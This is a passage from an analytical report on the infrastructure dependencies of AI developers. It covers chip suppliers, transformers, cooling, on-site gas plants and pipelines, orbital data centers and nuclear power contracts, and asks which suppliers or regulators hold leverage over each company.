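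Losing Anthropic would hurt Amazon too. By early 2026 Amazon had deployed 1.4 million Trainium2 chips, which would draw about 1.2 gigawatts. If half of Anthropic's estimated 1.4 gigawatts ran on Trainium2, Anthropic used 0.7 gigawatts, or 58 percent of Amazon's Trainium2 capacity. Google could more easily do without Anthropic because it has many more uses for TPUs, including its own models.

Anthropic has protected itself mainly by adding partners. It uses three kinds of chips, so no single cloud company could cut off all its computing power. It has also agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 alone adds about 300,000 H100-equivalents, a quarter of what Anthropic had at the end of 2025, but Anthropic is renting from SpaceX, another competitor.

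Buying TPUs outright would give AI developers more independence. Epoch AI reports that Broadcom plans to sell them directly to customers such as Anthropic. Anthropic could then keep running the chips during a dispute with Google, but it would still need Google's designs for the next generation.

OpenAI's own chip, Jalapeño, may leave it partly dependent on Microsoft. Broadcom reportedly demanded that Microsoft guarantee to buy 40 percent of the chip's output to secure the first phase, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Broadcom unveil "Jalapeño," a custom chip built for LLM inference*. As reported, the guarantee would oblige Microsoft to pay for the chips but give it no right over OpenAI. OpenAI would benefit because Microsoft would pay for two fifths of the first production, but Microsoft would own those chips and OpenAI would have to rent hardware it designed. If Microsoft refused,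 OpenAI might have to find another buyer before Broadcom would go ahead.

### Transformers, switchgear and cooling

Even a developer that owns its land, buildings and chips must buy the equipment that brings in power and removes heat. Transformers change the voltage of electricity. The Abilene campus receives power at 138,000 and 345,000 volts, while computer equipment runs on a few hundred or less. Switchgear, made up of heavy-duty switches and circuit breakers, distributes the power and isolates faults. A site with its own gas turbines also needs transformers and switchgear.

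In recent years, buyers have typically waited two to four years for the largest transformers and one to three years for high-voltage switchgear. Large chillers, which cool the water or other liquid in a data center, have usually taken about a year or less. Big customers can shorten the wait by reserving factory slots before choosing a site.

A landlord with electrical equipment already in place can save a developer much of the wait for power. Lancium's campus had a 200-megawatt substation from 2022, which the company expanded in 2024 to a capacity sufficient for the first two buildings. Builders finished energizing the campus's 345,000-volt substation in March 2026, about six months after the first building opened. A developer starting with an empty field would have had to wait for a substation or generate its own power.

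Hitachi Energy, Siemens Energy, GE Vernova and several South Korean companies all sell large transformers, so none of them has a monopoly like ASML's. If one refused to supply a developer, the developer could order from another but would join the back of a long queue. The refusal would delay new sites, but existing ones would keep running because a good transformer lasts for decades.

A breakdown is more dangerous. Suppose a one-gigawatt site needs five large transformers and owns six. It can lose one without harm, but if a second fails, it has to shut down a fifth of its chips until a replacement arrives, which could take years. A seventh transformer would cost far less than leaving those chips idle, so a careful owner can remove most of the supplier's leverage in advance.

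Cooling failures take effect much faster. Chips can overheat within minutes if the pumps stop, so operators keep spare pumps and chillers on site. Crusoe's buildings in Abilene pipe liquid directly to the chips and reuse it in a closed loop, and at least six of the seven Stargate sites use closed loops. These leave a local water utility with little to withhold, although they use more energy than evaporative cooling, according to Epoch AI.

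### Data centers in orbit

SpaceX wants to put much of its future computing power on satellites. In January 2026 it asked for permission to launch up to a million of them as orbital data centers, in an application to the Federal Communications Commission, which licenses the radio links of US satellites. The plan relies on Starship, SpaceX's largest rocket, and on chips from Terafab, which will not reach volume production before late 2028 even on Musk's schedule. SpaceX could launch chips bought from other companies sooner, but Colossus will probably do most of its AI work for several more years.

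The amount of hardware is daunting. Sunlight above the atmosphere carries about 1,360 watts per square meter. Solar cells that convert a quarter of it would have to cover about 2.9 square kilometers to supply one gigawatt, roughly the power of Colossus. The satellites would also have to get rid of the same gigawatt as heat. With no air or water to carry heat away, they can only radiate it, at a rate of

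*P* = 2*εσAT*⁴

where *P* is the power in watts, *A* is the area of a flat panel that radiates from both sides, *T* is its temperature in kelvins, *ε* measures how well its surface radiates, and *σ* is a physical constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. A panel at 60 °C (333 kelvins) with an *ε* of 0.9 sheds about 1,250 watts per square meter. A gigawatt therefore needs about 0.8 square kilometers of panels, and more once they absorb heat from the Sun and Earth. If each satellite supplied 100 kilowatts, SpaceX would need 10,000 of them to match Colossus.

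SpaceX would need no landlord, gas pipeline, grid connection or local air permit for data centers in orbit. Towns and utilities would lose their leverage over the computers, though not over the ground stations and launch sites. The federal government would gain some leverage, because SpaceX needs radio licenses from the FCC and launch licenses from the Federal Aviation Administration, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 requires the United States to authorize and continually supervise what its companies do in space.

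Satellites would also make SpaceX more dependent on new deliveries. Technicians can replace a failed chip at Colossus, but they can't easily reach one in orbit. If satellites lasted five years, SpaceX would have to replace a fifth of them every year to keep the fleet the same size. A ban on launches wouldn't stop the satellites already in orbit, but if their ages were evenly spread, about half would be gone after two and a half years. OpenAI or Google could also build data centers in orbit, but they would probably have to buy many of their launches from SpaceX.

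## Private gas power: turbines, engines, fuel cells and pipelines

A developer that doesn't want to wait for a utility usually burns natural gas at its own site. A new site in Virginia's main data center district can wait seven years for a grid connection, Thomas reports in *Bypassing the Grid*. Thomas runs Cleanview, a firm that tracks American data centers and their power plants. Vantage, a data center builder, has run one Virginia site entirely on its own turbines since September 2025, according to Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants*.

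The wait is long because a utility has to study whether its plants and lines can carry the new load, then build what is missing. *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the United States adds about 15 gigawatts of dependable generating capacity a year, while new data centers would add 21 gigawatts of demand in 2026 alone. It also describes utilities that promise power for 2027 and then delay it to 2029, often without paying a penalty.

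A private plant is expensive, but the delay it avoids costs more. *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) puts the price of a plant at about $5 billion for a site with a gigawatt of computers. Thomas estimates that such a site brings in $10 billion to $12 billion a year, based on what a cloud company can charge for its chips, so the plant costs five or six months' revenue. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that a developer selling a leading model's answers may earn far more, up to $100 billion a year per gigawatt.

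### How an off-grid plant works

Some behind-the-meter plants share the load with the grid, but an off-grid plant has no working grid connection and must supply all of the site's power itself.

Utilities usually buy heavy-duty gas turbines, which produce about 400 megawatts each and use fuel most efficiently when their exhaust heat drives a second, steam-powered turbine. Few data centers use them because some buyers must wait until the early 2030s for delivery. Developers often choose aeroderivative turbines instead, which are jet engines adapted to drive a generator and produce 30 to 115 megawatts each. Other developers install hundreds of reciprocating engines, which have pistons like a truck's engine and produce 0.5 to 20 megawatts each. Fuel cells turn gas into electricity through a chemical reaction, without a flame, so they emit much less of the pollution that air permits limit.

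Small units also make it cheaper to keep spares. A 400-megawatt site that runs on one large turbine needs a second one to keep going when the first stops. With 20-megawatt units, it needs 20 and a few spares. If each unit works 92 percent of the time and units fail independently, a site with exactly 20 would have all of them working only 19 percent of the time. With 24 units, at least 20 would be working 96 percent of the time, and with 26, 99.6 percent of the time.

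The American grid averages about 99.93 percent reliability, according to Holbrook and colleagues, so an off-grid developer pays for a lot of idle equipment and may still get less reliable power. It would need even more spares if The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) is right that gas plants typically spend a third or more of the year out of service. But Holbrook and colleagues assume that engines run for 8,000 of the year's 8,760 hours, or 91 percent. Spare generators don't help if the gas supply stops, because every unit on the site runs on gas.

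AI training puts an unusual strain on generators because thousands of chips start and stop working at the same time. At Colossus 1, the load jumped by 10 to 20 megawatts several times a second. Turbines can't follow such changes, and the resulting vibration shortens the life of their shafts. xAI therefore installed 150 megawatts of Tesla's Megapack batteries, which respond in milliseconds. It has since added many more. A satellite image from July 2026 showed 720 Megapacks, according to Canary Media's *xAI has quietly built a massive battery at its Memphis data center*. By November, SpaceX was installing 5.9 gigawatt-hours of batteries at Colossus 2, as Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel reported in *Elon Is Doing It Again* (2026). Fully charged, those batteries could run a gigawatt of equipment for about six hours.

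An off-grid plant must also protect itself from short circuits. Ordinary circuit breakers detect them by the surge of current. Engines and turbines deliver five to ten times their normal current into a short circuit, but batteries and fuel cells deliver only 1.2 to 2 times, which may be too little to trip the breaker. Sites without engines or turbines need extra equipment, such as large spinning machines that supply the surge.

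Many developers accept these difficulties for only a few years. They start on gas, connect to the grid when the utility is ready and keep the generators as backup. Training suits this arrangement because a developer can save a training run's progress at intervals and resume after a power failure. A power failure during inference cuts off customers, but Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues find that AI developers have begun to tolerate more interruptions there too. Meta designs many of its AI data centers to be available 99 percent of the time, which allows more than three and a half days without service each year.

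### Plans and running plants

In mid-2026 Thomas counted 59 data centers that planned about 90 gigawatts of their own generation. Only about 2 gigawatts was running, and xAI had 1.5 of that. Three fifths of the total existed only as announcements or early plans. Bloomberg's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026) reports that BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, had also found 2 gigawatts of on-site gas power running in March, though its count was worldwide.

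Later counts are much higher. *U.S. gas power proposals tied to data centers nearly double* (Martos, 2026) gives Global Energy Monitor's figures for August, and *Data center developers plan more than 100 off-grid gas plants* (Newsroom America, 2026) gives newer figures from Cleanview.

| Count | Total | Under construction | Running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas, mid-2026 | About 90 GW planned | 1.1 GW | 2 GW |
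| Martos, August 2026 | 189 GW in development | 16.9 GW | Not covered |
| Holbrook and colleagues, September 2026 | 75 GW of binding orders | Not given | About 3 GW of computers by year-end |
| Newsroom America, November 2026 | Over 115 GW planned | 15.8 GW | 4.9 GW |

The totals differ because the researchers count different things. Global Energy Monitor includes plants that mainly serve data centers even if they are on a different site. SemiAnalysis, where Holbrook and colleagues work, counts only equipment with firm orders. Its figure of 3 gigawatts for operating sites is compatible with Cleanview's 4.9 gigawatts because it covers only power for the computers, while Cleanview's figure covers generators, which also power cooling and include spares.

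Cleanview's figure for capacity under construction rose fourteenfold in about five months, faster than anyone could have started building. *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW* (Thomas, 2026) reports that this capacity had roughly quadrupled since June. Cleanview changed its tracking system at the same time, which probably explains much of the difference.

Many of the plans are doubtful. More than half of the data center projects in Martos' count have no named maker for their turbines or engines, and nearly a quarter have no stated starting year. Binding orders are better evidence, but some buyers have paid deposits on turbines without having a site for them. Still, developers are adding capacity faster than Thomas expected. In mid-2026 he forecast 5 to 13 gigawatts by the end of 2027, and developers had nearly reached the lower figure a year early.

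### Who is behind the largest plants

xAI comes closest to controlling its own power, while OpenAI gets most of its private power through other companies.

| Site | Main user | Generators | Company behind the plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 and 2 | xAI | 1.5 GW of turbines in mid-2026 | xAI and its affiliate MZX Tech |
| Stargate Abilene | OpenAI | 360 MW of turbines | A campus association; Crusoe built the plant |
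| Stargate Frontier | OpenAI | 2.58 GW of engines | VoltaGrid |
| Stargate Jupiter | OpenAI | 2.45 GW of fuel cells | Oracle, under an agreement with Bloom Energy |
| Goodnight | Google | 933 MW of turbines | Crusoe |

#### Colossus

xAI started Colossus 1 in 2024 with mobile generators from VoltaGrid, a company that supplies gas power to sites without a grid connection. For Colossus 2, an xAI affiliate bought a former power plant site in Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state line from the data center. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted*, reported on the turbines xAI installed for Colossus 2 without permits. Mississippi has since approved a permanent plant with 41 turbines and a capacity of 1.2 gigawatts.

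MZX Tech owns both the land under Colossus 2 and a nearby power plant, according to Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026). xAI bought or leased the mobile turbines. The owner of a leased turbine has some leverage but, as with leased GPUs, would have to remove the equipment from a site that xAI controls.

Colossus 2 no longer relies on gas alone. On November 29 Musk wrote that SpaceX was connecting it to the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned utility, and that the link would provide almost a gigawatt. Daily Memphian's *SpacesXSI connected to the TVA grid* reported the next day that the two were officially linked. The size of the supply is less certain. In August, TVA's board had approved a request for more than 100 megawatts, and Voltgrid News found no larger figure from TVA. SpaceX is paying for the transmission lines and transformers, or has at least agreed to build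 them.

Even with this link, SpaceX builds data centers faster than it finds power for them. Knuhtsen and colleagues identified more than 9 gigawatts of data center capacity on the way but only a little over 8 gigawatts of power to run it.

#### The three Stargate plants

Crusoe finished the ten turbines at Abilene, a mix of GE Vernova and Caterpillar units, both American-made brands, in January 2026. It has ordered 29 turbines from GE Vernova, totaling nearly a gigawatt, and those not yet installed may go to Abilene or to other sites. Crusoe also applied to build the plant's gas pipeline itself. Once the grid connection can supply the whole campus, the turbines can become backup.

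The Frontier campus in Shackelford County, Texas, will use about 620 INNIO Jenbacher engines with a total capacity of 2.58 gigawatts. Its computers will use 1.4 gigawatts, leaving the rest for cooling and to cover for engines that are being serviced or have broken down. In September, Holbrook and colleagues expected the campus to start operating soon. VoltaGrid sells electricity under long contracts that guarantee capacity and reliability, much like a small private utility. Its contract is with Oracle, so OpenAI, the final user, depends on VoltaGrid to deliver the power and on Oracle to keep paying for it.

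At Jupiter, in southern New Mexico, Oracle and its partner BorderPlex replaced a planned fleet of turbines with Bloom's fuel cells after local opposition, and a court halted the new permit proceedings in August. The gas pipeline is also late. Transwestern, the pipeline company, had a contract to start deliveries on August 15, 2026, but had no approved route by then and now aims for February 2027. Oracle cannot use the fuel cells until gas arrives, whether it owns or rents them. Holbrook and colleagues expect the first gas in April or May and full power in mid-2028.

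Jupiter also tests fuel cells at a new scale. The fuel cells work with supercapacitors to follow sudden changes in load. Supercapacitors store a small amount of energy and release it very quickly. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that the site needs 1.6 gigawatts of them, nearly thirty times the largest existing installation.

#### Goodnight and other hyperscaler sites

Crusoe's permits for the Goodnight campus, in the Texas Panhandle, list 20 turbines. Thirteen come from ProEnergy, which converts old Boeing 747 engines into 50-megawatt generators. By mid-2026 Google had confirmed that it was working with Crusoe but had not publicly committed to buying the gas plant's output. In September, Holbrook and colleagues went further, describing Google as installing the turbines at a flagship off-grid campus. They also report that Google will use 900 megawatts of Bloom fuel cells and more than a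 gigawatt of Mitsubishi heavy-duty turbines in Wyoming.

Microsoft contracted for more than 5 gigawatts of behind-the-meter capacity in roughly the first eight months of 2026. Over half comes from Chevron, which is building Microsoft a gas plant in West Texas. About 30 miles away, Amazon is developing an 8,000-acre site in Pecos County that will be among the country's largest single sources of carbon pollution, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic bought little private gas power before the summer but had become one of the largest buyers by October.

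### Alphabet's purchase of Intersect

Google's parent company, Alphabet, went further in December 2025 and agreed to buy Intersect, a power developer that plans power plants and data centers together, for $4.75 billion in cash plus assumed debt. Alphabet expected Intersect to have 10.8 gigawatts of generation running or in development by 2028. The deal excluded Intersect's operating plants in Texas and all its California projects, so Alphabet was buying mostly unfinished projects and a staff that knows how to find land, negotiate grid connections and get plants built.

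That staff could make Google less dependent on companies such as Crusoe. Google would still have to buy generators, solar panels, batteries and transformers, and it would need gas for any gas plant Intersect built. But Intersect has specialized in solar power and batteries, which need no fuel deliveries. One of its projects combines solar power and batteries with a Google data center in Haskell County, Texas.

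Solar power is hard to use without a grid. If panels average a quarter of their maximum output, a one-gigawatt data center needs 4 gigawatts of them. To get through 14 hours without sun, it also needs 14 gigawatt-hours of batteries, more than twice the amount SpaceX was installing at Colossus 2. A run of cloudy days would still leave it short of power. Holbrook and colleagues note that Google's large solar and battery sites remain connected to the grid. Intersect is therefore more likely to reduce Google's dependence on gas suppliers than on utilities.

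### The makers of turbines, engines and fuel cells

Five manufacturers account for 94 percent of the capacity that Thomas found in permits or already installed. Caterpillar has 33 percent, GE Vernova 32, Bloom 14, INNIO Jenbacher 11 and ProEnergy 4. On the index that Akimitsu used for chips, the market scores about 2,450, which counts as highly concentrated but is far below the scores for high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging.

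New manufacturers are also entering the market. Holbrook and colleagues counted 22 manufacturers with off-grid data center orders of several hundred megawatts, up from 12 a year earlier. Crusoe ordered 29 turbines for $1.25 billion from Boom Supersonic, an aircraft company that had never sold a generator. If one manufacturer refused to supply a developer, the developer could redesign its plant around another company's machines, whereas TSMC's customers have no comparable alternative.

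The difficulty is the wait between ordering equipment and receiving it. Gas turbines take three to four years, about twice as long as they used to, and some turbine makers have no openings until after 2030. Engines arrive much sooner. A developer in West Virginia ordered 2 gigawatts of Caterpillar engines in January 2026 for delivery between September 2026 and August 2027, a wait of 8 to 19 months. Bloom planned to double its output to 2 gigawatts a year by the end of 2026, but even at that rate, supplying Jupiter alone would take more than a year.

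A developer in a hurry can buy another customer's place in the queue for a turbine. In one sale, the buyer paid 16 percent more than the turbine's original price, or 46 percent more once all costs were included. The extra cost is small compared with the revenue from opening earlier. Manufacturers can therefore delay new sites, but a wealthy developer can usually get around a delay at any one manufacturer.

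After installation, the manufacturer's main leverage comes from maintenance. Caterpillar's engines need work on their upper parts after about 20,000 hours and a major overhaul after 80,000. Jenbacher's need a major overhaul after 60,000 or 80,000 hours. An engine that runs 8,000 hours a year reaches 20,000 hours in two and a half years and 60,000 in seven and a half. At that rate, with overhauls every 60,000 hours, Frontier's 620 engines would average about 83 major overhauls a year over the long run.

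A refusal to supply parts would weaken a plant over years. Spare generators would make up for the first losses, and the owner could strip some engines for parts to keep others running. Old aircraft engines are easier to keep running, because companies such as ProEnergy overhaul them without help from the original turbine seller. Bloom's customers have fewer alternatives, since Bloom does most of the installation and maintenance itself.

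### A day's fuel for one gigawatt

Gas runs out much faster than spare parts. An engine or small turbine needs about 9,000 British thermal units (Btu) of heat to produce one kilowatt-hour of electricity. A plant that supplies one gigawatt, or a million kilowatts, around the clock therefore needs

1,000,000 × 24 × 9,000 = 216 billion Btu a day.

A cubic foot of natural gas contains about 1,036 Btu, so the plant burns roughly 208 million cubic feet a day. An actual contract implies a similar rate. The pipeline company Energy Transfer agreed to deliver 150 million cubic feet a day to a Texas campus called Nexus Hubbard. Holbrook and colleagues say that is enough gas for about 750 megawatts of engines. That works out to 200 million cubic feet a day per gigawatt.

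Few sites could store such quantities for long. Liquefying gas shrinks it about 600 times, but a day's supply would still take up 9,800 cubic meters and fill more than 200 tanker trucks. A tank of 180,000 cubic meters, as large as those at export terminals, would hold 18 days' supply, and filling it by road would take about 4,000 truckloads. Some turbines can burn diesel instead, but replacing a day's gas would take nearly 1.6 million gallons.

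A gas supplier's leverage lies in its ability to stop deliveries, as with gallium in chipmaking. The price of gas hardly matters by comparison. At an assumed $3.50 per million Btu, a year's fuel for a one-gigawatt site costs about $276 million, or 2 to 3 percent of the revenue that Thomas estimates for the site, so the developer could pay double without much trouble.

A developer can partly protect its gas supply by contract. Firm service reserves a fixed daily amount of the pipeline's capacity, while interruptible service lets the pipeline company cut deliveries when capacity runs short. A developer's gas contract is often a better guide to its real plans than its permit. For example, Nexus Hubbard applied to run 5,230 megawatts of generators, seven times as much as its known gas contract could fuel.

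A developer can also build its own pipeline. In Texas this requires few approvals beyond the state's, and one developer budgeted $120 million for a 31-mile extension. But a private pipeline only carries gas from a larger system, whose owner can cut off the supply. A second connection to a different system offers better protection, if the developer builds it early enough. Energy Transfer allowed 19 months between the federal application and the first gas for a Louisiana line only 13 miles long.

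### A pipeline compared with a utility

A utility has most of its leverage before a data center opens, when it can keep the developer waiting years for power. A private plant removes most of that leverage, as it already has at several of the sites described here.

Once a site is running, depending on a pipeline can be riskier than depending on a utility. The grid draws on many power plants and several fuels, so no single gas supplier can black out the grid's customers, but an off-grid site may have only one pipeline. Gas supplies can also fail unintentionally, as in February 2021, when freezing weather cut gas production in Texas by almost half. A data center with only gas generators would have had to compete for what was left.

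Relying on the grid is also risky. A Texas law passed in 2025 lets ERCOT, which runs most of the state's grid, disconnect users of more than 75 megawatts when supplies are tight. Buying the output of an existing power plant next door doesn't avoid this risk. ERCOT had reported two such arrangements by May 2026, and in both, the data center must use less power or switch to backup so that the plant can return its full output to the grid within 30 minutes of an order. A new plant with no grid connection has no such obligation.

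A private utility or pipeline company would find it difficult to refuse service. Utilities generally have a legal duty to serve customers on published terms, and a pipeline company that broke a firm contract would face a lawsuit from its customer and probably action by its regulator. A government order would be a more effective way to stop either service. Who could issue it depends on the site, since Texas regulates pipelines within the state while federal regulators oversee those that cross state lines.

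A site with both gas power and a grid connection is harder to stop, but only to the extent that each can carry the load alone. Holbrook and colleagues give the example of a 1,000-megawatt data center with its own gas plant and a grid connection limited to 250 megawatts. If the gas stopped, three quarters of the load would have to shut down. Colossus 2 could keep more of its load running if TVA really supplies almost a gigawatt. No pipeline company could then stop the whole site, but the federal government could act on both supplies because it owns TVA and regulates interstate pipelines.

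## Nuclear power: contracts, restarts and new reactors

A conventional reactor runs for 18 to 24 months on one load of fuel, whereas a gas plant stops soon after its pipeline supply is cut. A developer with its own reactor would therefore have a far larger fuel reserve than one with gas turbines, but none of the five companies has its own reactor. Google, Amazon and Microsoft have instead signed contracts with the owners of nuclear plants, and the electricity travels over the public grid.

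| Plant and owner | Buyer | Capacity | Contract length | Promised date | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Susquehanna, Pennsylvania (Talen) | Amazon | 1,920 MW | Through 2042 | Full amount by 2032 | Running |
| Calvert Cliffs, Maryland (Constellation) | Amazon | 690 MW | 20 years | Extra 190 MW in 2030–2032 | Running, upgrades to come |
| Eleven reactors in three states (Constellation) | Google | 890 MW of added output | 20 years | End of 2032 | Running, upgrades to come |
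| Crane, Pennsylvania (Constellation) | Microsoft | 835 MW | 20 years | 2027 | Awaiting final approval in September |
| Duane Arnold, Iowa (NextEra) | Google | Over 600 MW | 25 years | Early 2029 | Preparing to restart |
| Hermes 2, Tennessee (Kairos) | Google, through TVA | 50 MW | Not disclosed | 2030 | Has a construction permit |
| Cascade, Washington (Energy Northwest) | Amazon | 320 MW at first | Not disclosed | 2030s | Planned |

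At the running plants, Amazon and Google have an agreed price and a claim on output. The buyers at Crane and Duane Arnold had somewhat more influence, because the owners would probably not have reopened the plants without a large buyer, but most of it ended when they signed the contracts. Amazon comes closest to ownership at Cascade. In 2024 it led a $500 million investment in X-energy, which designed the reactor, but Energy Northwest, a public power agency, would own the plant.

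### How a power purchase agreement works

A power purchase agreement is a long-term contract to buy a plant's output without owning the plant. When the plant and the data center share a grid, the plant's electricity mixes with power from every other source. Nobody can direct a particular reactor's output to a particular building, so the contract mainly determines who pays whom.

In one common form, the plant sells its power at the market price and then settles the difference with the buyer:

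payment to the plant = (agreed price − market price) × megawatt-hours produced

If the agreed price is $70 and the market price is $50, the buyer pays the plant's owner $20 per megawatt-hour. If the market price rises to $100, the owner pays the buyer $30. The owner gets a steady income, which helps it borrow for repairs and upgrades, and the buyer gets a predictable cost.

Amazon's contract at Susquehanna is closer to an ordinary retail electricity purchase. According to Talen Energy (2025), the plant supplies the regional grid, Talen acts as Amazon's retail supplier, and the utility PPL delivers the power. Quartr's *Talen Energy (TLNE) Status Update summary* (2025) values the contract at $18 billion over 17 years. If Amazon took all 1,920 megawatts continuously for all 17 years, it would receive 286 million megawatt-hours at about $63 each. Deliveries start lower and grow until 2032, so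 the actual average price must be higher.

Neither kind of contract lets a data center run without the grid. The data center keeps running on power from other plants when the reactor shuts down for refueling, but it loses power if the local transmission line fails, even while the reactor is still producing. A nuclear company that broke its contract would therefore cost the developer money but wouldn't cut off the data center's power. PPL could cut it off, and so could the grid operator in an emergency.

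### The attempt at a direct connection

Amazon first tried to get Susquehanna's power without relying on the grid for delivery. In March 2024 a Talen affiliate sold Amazon a data center campus beside the plant for $650 million, according to S&P Global (2024). The campus was to use up to 960 of Susquehanna's roughly 2,500 megawatts of capacity. Cables would carry the power directly from the plant to the data center, ahead of the meter where the plant joins the grid, so Amazon could start sooner and avoid most transmission charges.

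The plan needed a change to the plant's grid connection agreement, which already allowed 300 megawatts of direct supply. PJM, which runs the grid in 13 states from Illinois to New Jersey, asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to raise that to 480 megawatts. Two large utilities, Exelon and American Electric Power, objected. They argued that the data center would still draw power from the grid whenever the reactors had trouble, while other customers paid up to $140 million a year in transmission costs that it avoided.

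FERC rejected the change in November 2024 by two votes to one. The majority found that PJM hadn't shown why this plant needed terms different from the standard agreement. Chairman Willie Phillips dissented because he thought the decision would harm the grid's reliability and national security. Talen told investors that work would continue under the 300-megawatt limit while it asked FERC to reconsider, according to a call transcript in Statementdog's *Talen Energy Corp (TLN) 2024 Q3 法說會逐字稿*. FERC denied the request in April 2025.

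Two months later Talen and Amazon signed the current contract, for twice the power of the original campus. It moves the data center to the grid side of the meter. Talen planned to make that change in spring 2026, while one of the reactors was down for refueling. Quartr notes that the new contract doesn't need FERC's approval and that Amazon can use the power at several sites. Talen was still counting on the contract for income through 2036 in its *Talen Signs 750 MW Long-Term Capacity Agreement* (2026), published in November.

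This is one of the few cases in which a federal agency has blocked part of an AI company's plan to get power. The decision delayed Amazon by about seven months and did not reduce the amount of power it could buy. But Amazon resolved FERC's objection, which concerned the fairness of a grid agreement, by accepting the dependence on PPL and PJM that its first plan would have reduced.

In December 2025, FERC ordered PJM to write rules for large users located at power plants. The order describes new kinds of grid service for them. A data center could reserve a fixed amount of grid power and pay for that amount instead of its whole demand. It could also take grid power only when the grid had spare capacity, either permanently or until the utility finished upgrading its lines.

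Direct connection is therefore possible again, but the power is less reliable unless the data center also reserves enough from the grid. A 1,000-megawatt data center beside a reactor might, for example, reserve 200 megawatts. When the reactor shuts down for a month to refuel, the data center must find 800 megawatts elsewhere or turn off most of its chips. If it reserves the full 1,000 megawatts, it can keep running, but it pays for and depends on the grid much as any other customer does.

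### More power from running reactors

Buying power from an existing plant adds no electricity to the grid unless the plant produces more. Amazon and Google have begun to pay for uprates, which raise a reactor's output by replacing parts such as turbines, steam generators and controls. *Why we're backing America's existing nuclear plants* (Corio, 2026) describes Google's contract for 890 megawatts of uprates at six Constellation plants in Illinois, Pennsylvania and New Jersey. Canary Media's *Constellation and Google go in on nuclear uprates* puts the deal at $4.3 billion, or about $4.8 million per megawatt.

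Constellation (2026) announced its Calvert Cliffs contract with Amazon less than a week before the Google deal. Only 190 of the 690 megawatts are new, and the rest comes from reactors that have run since the 1970s, according to World Nuclear News' *Constellation, Amazon agree nuclear-focused power purchase deal* (2026). Walton (2026) calculates in *Constellation, Google strike 890-MW nuclear deal in PJM* that the two contracts together support almost 1.1 gigawatts of expansions. In October the Department of Energy offered Constellation a conditional loan of up to $5 billion for 1.1 gigawatts of uprates, Patel (2026) reports in *DOE Offers Constellation Up to $5B Loan*.

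Although uprates are quick for nuclear projects, a developer that signed in October 2026 will wait three to six years for the added output, which is slow by AI standards. Other recent contracts involve similar waits. The American Nuclear Society's *Second-quarter updates from Constellation* reports that the company's latest long-term sales all begin between 2029 and 2032. Walmart was one of the buyers, so AI companies also compete with businesses in other industries for nuclear power.

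### Restarts at Crane and Duane Arnold

Crane is the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, whose other reactor partly melted down in 1979. Its owner closed it in 2019 because it was losing money. In 2024, Microsoft agreed to buy its output for 20 years. Constellation first aimed to reopen the reactor in 2028, but in June 2026 it was aiming for the end of 2027 (Acharya, 2026, *Three Mile Island restart closes in on NRC approval*).

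The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, finished its environmental review in September but still had to rule on an exemption and three license amendments, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart* (2026). Crane also needed the right to feed its power into the grid, without which even a plant ready to run would have been of little use to Microsoft. In June, FERC let Constellation transfer 760 megawatts of these rights from a plant in Philadelphia, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC and FERC boosts for Crane Clean Energy Center project* (2026).

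Google signed a similar contract in October 2025 for power from the Duane Arnold plant, which closed in 2020 after a windstorm damaged its cooling towers. NextEra plans to reopen it in early 2029. Tom's Hardware's *US restarts three shut-down nuclear reactors to feed AI data centers* counts 2.25 gigawatts of American restarts, but that total includes Palisades, in Michigan, whose output will go to rural electric cooperatives. AI companies can't make many more of these deals because few other closed reactors are intact enough to run again.

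### Small reactors from Kairos and X-energy

Small modular reactors produce less power than conventional ones, and their designers hope to save money by building many copies in factories. Kairos cools its reactor with molten salt. Google agreed in 2024 to support 500 megawatts of Kairos plants by 2035, starting with the 50-megawatt Hermes 2 in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. TVA, which also serves Colossus 2, will buy the plant's electricity and supply it to the grid that serves Google's data centers.

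X-energy's helium-cooled reactors produce 80 megawatts each, and Cascade would start with four. Amazon and X-energy hope to have 5 gigawatts operating across the United States by 2039.

These dates are doubtful, partly because neither Kairos nor X-energy has operated a commercial reactor. The last two conventional reactors completed in the United States, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, opened about seven years late. In 2023, a group of Utah utilities canceled what was to be the country's first small modular reactor plant, after the expected price of its power had risen by more than half. Even if Kairos and X-energy keep to their schedules, their first plants will together produce 370 megawatts, about a third of what Colossus uses.

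### Meta, OpenAI and xAI

Meta has bought more nuclear power than any of the three companies in the table, if all its announced plans are counted. It will take the 1,121-megawatt output of Constellation's Clinton plant in Illinois for 20 years from June 2027. In January 2026 it added contracts with Vistra, a power company, for about 2.1 gigawatts from two running plants in Ohio and 433 megawatts from increasing the output of existing reactors. It also agreed to help fund reactors from two young companies, TerraPower and Oklo, which might supply another 4 gigawatts by 2035.

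Meta's total, much like Google's and Amazon's, is split between running plants, which are dependable but already supplied the grid, and new reactors, which are uncertain. World Nuclear News reported in September 2026 that Bechtel, a large construction company, had withdrawn from a TerraPower project.

OpenAI and xAI appear to have no comparable contracts. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, chaired Oklo until April 2025, but Oklo has not announced a sale to OpenAI. OpenAI may benefit indirectly from Crane because it rents computing power from Microsoft. xAI gets some nuclear power through its TVA connection, because TVA generates about 40 percent of its electricity from reactors. Microsoft and TVA hold the rights to this power, so OpenAI or xAI would have no claim to it after a falling-out with its supplier.

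### What a load of fuel is worth

The case for nuclear independence rests on how little fuel a reactor uses. The yearly amount is

fuel = heat output × 365 ÷ burnup

where burnup is the energy that each tonne of fuel releases before it is spent. A conventional reactor turns about a third of its heat into electricity, so one gigawatt of electricity takes 3 gigawatts of heat. At a burnup of 50 gigawatt-days per tonne, it uses about 22 tonnes of fuel a year. A gas plant of the same size burns more than that in ten minutes.

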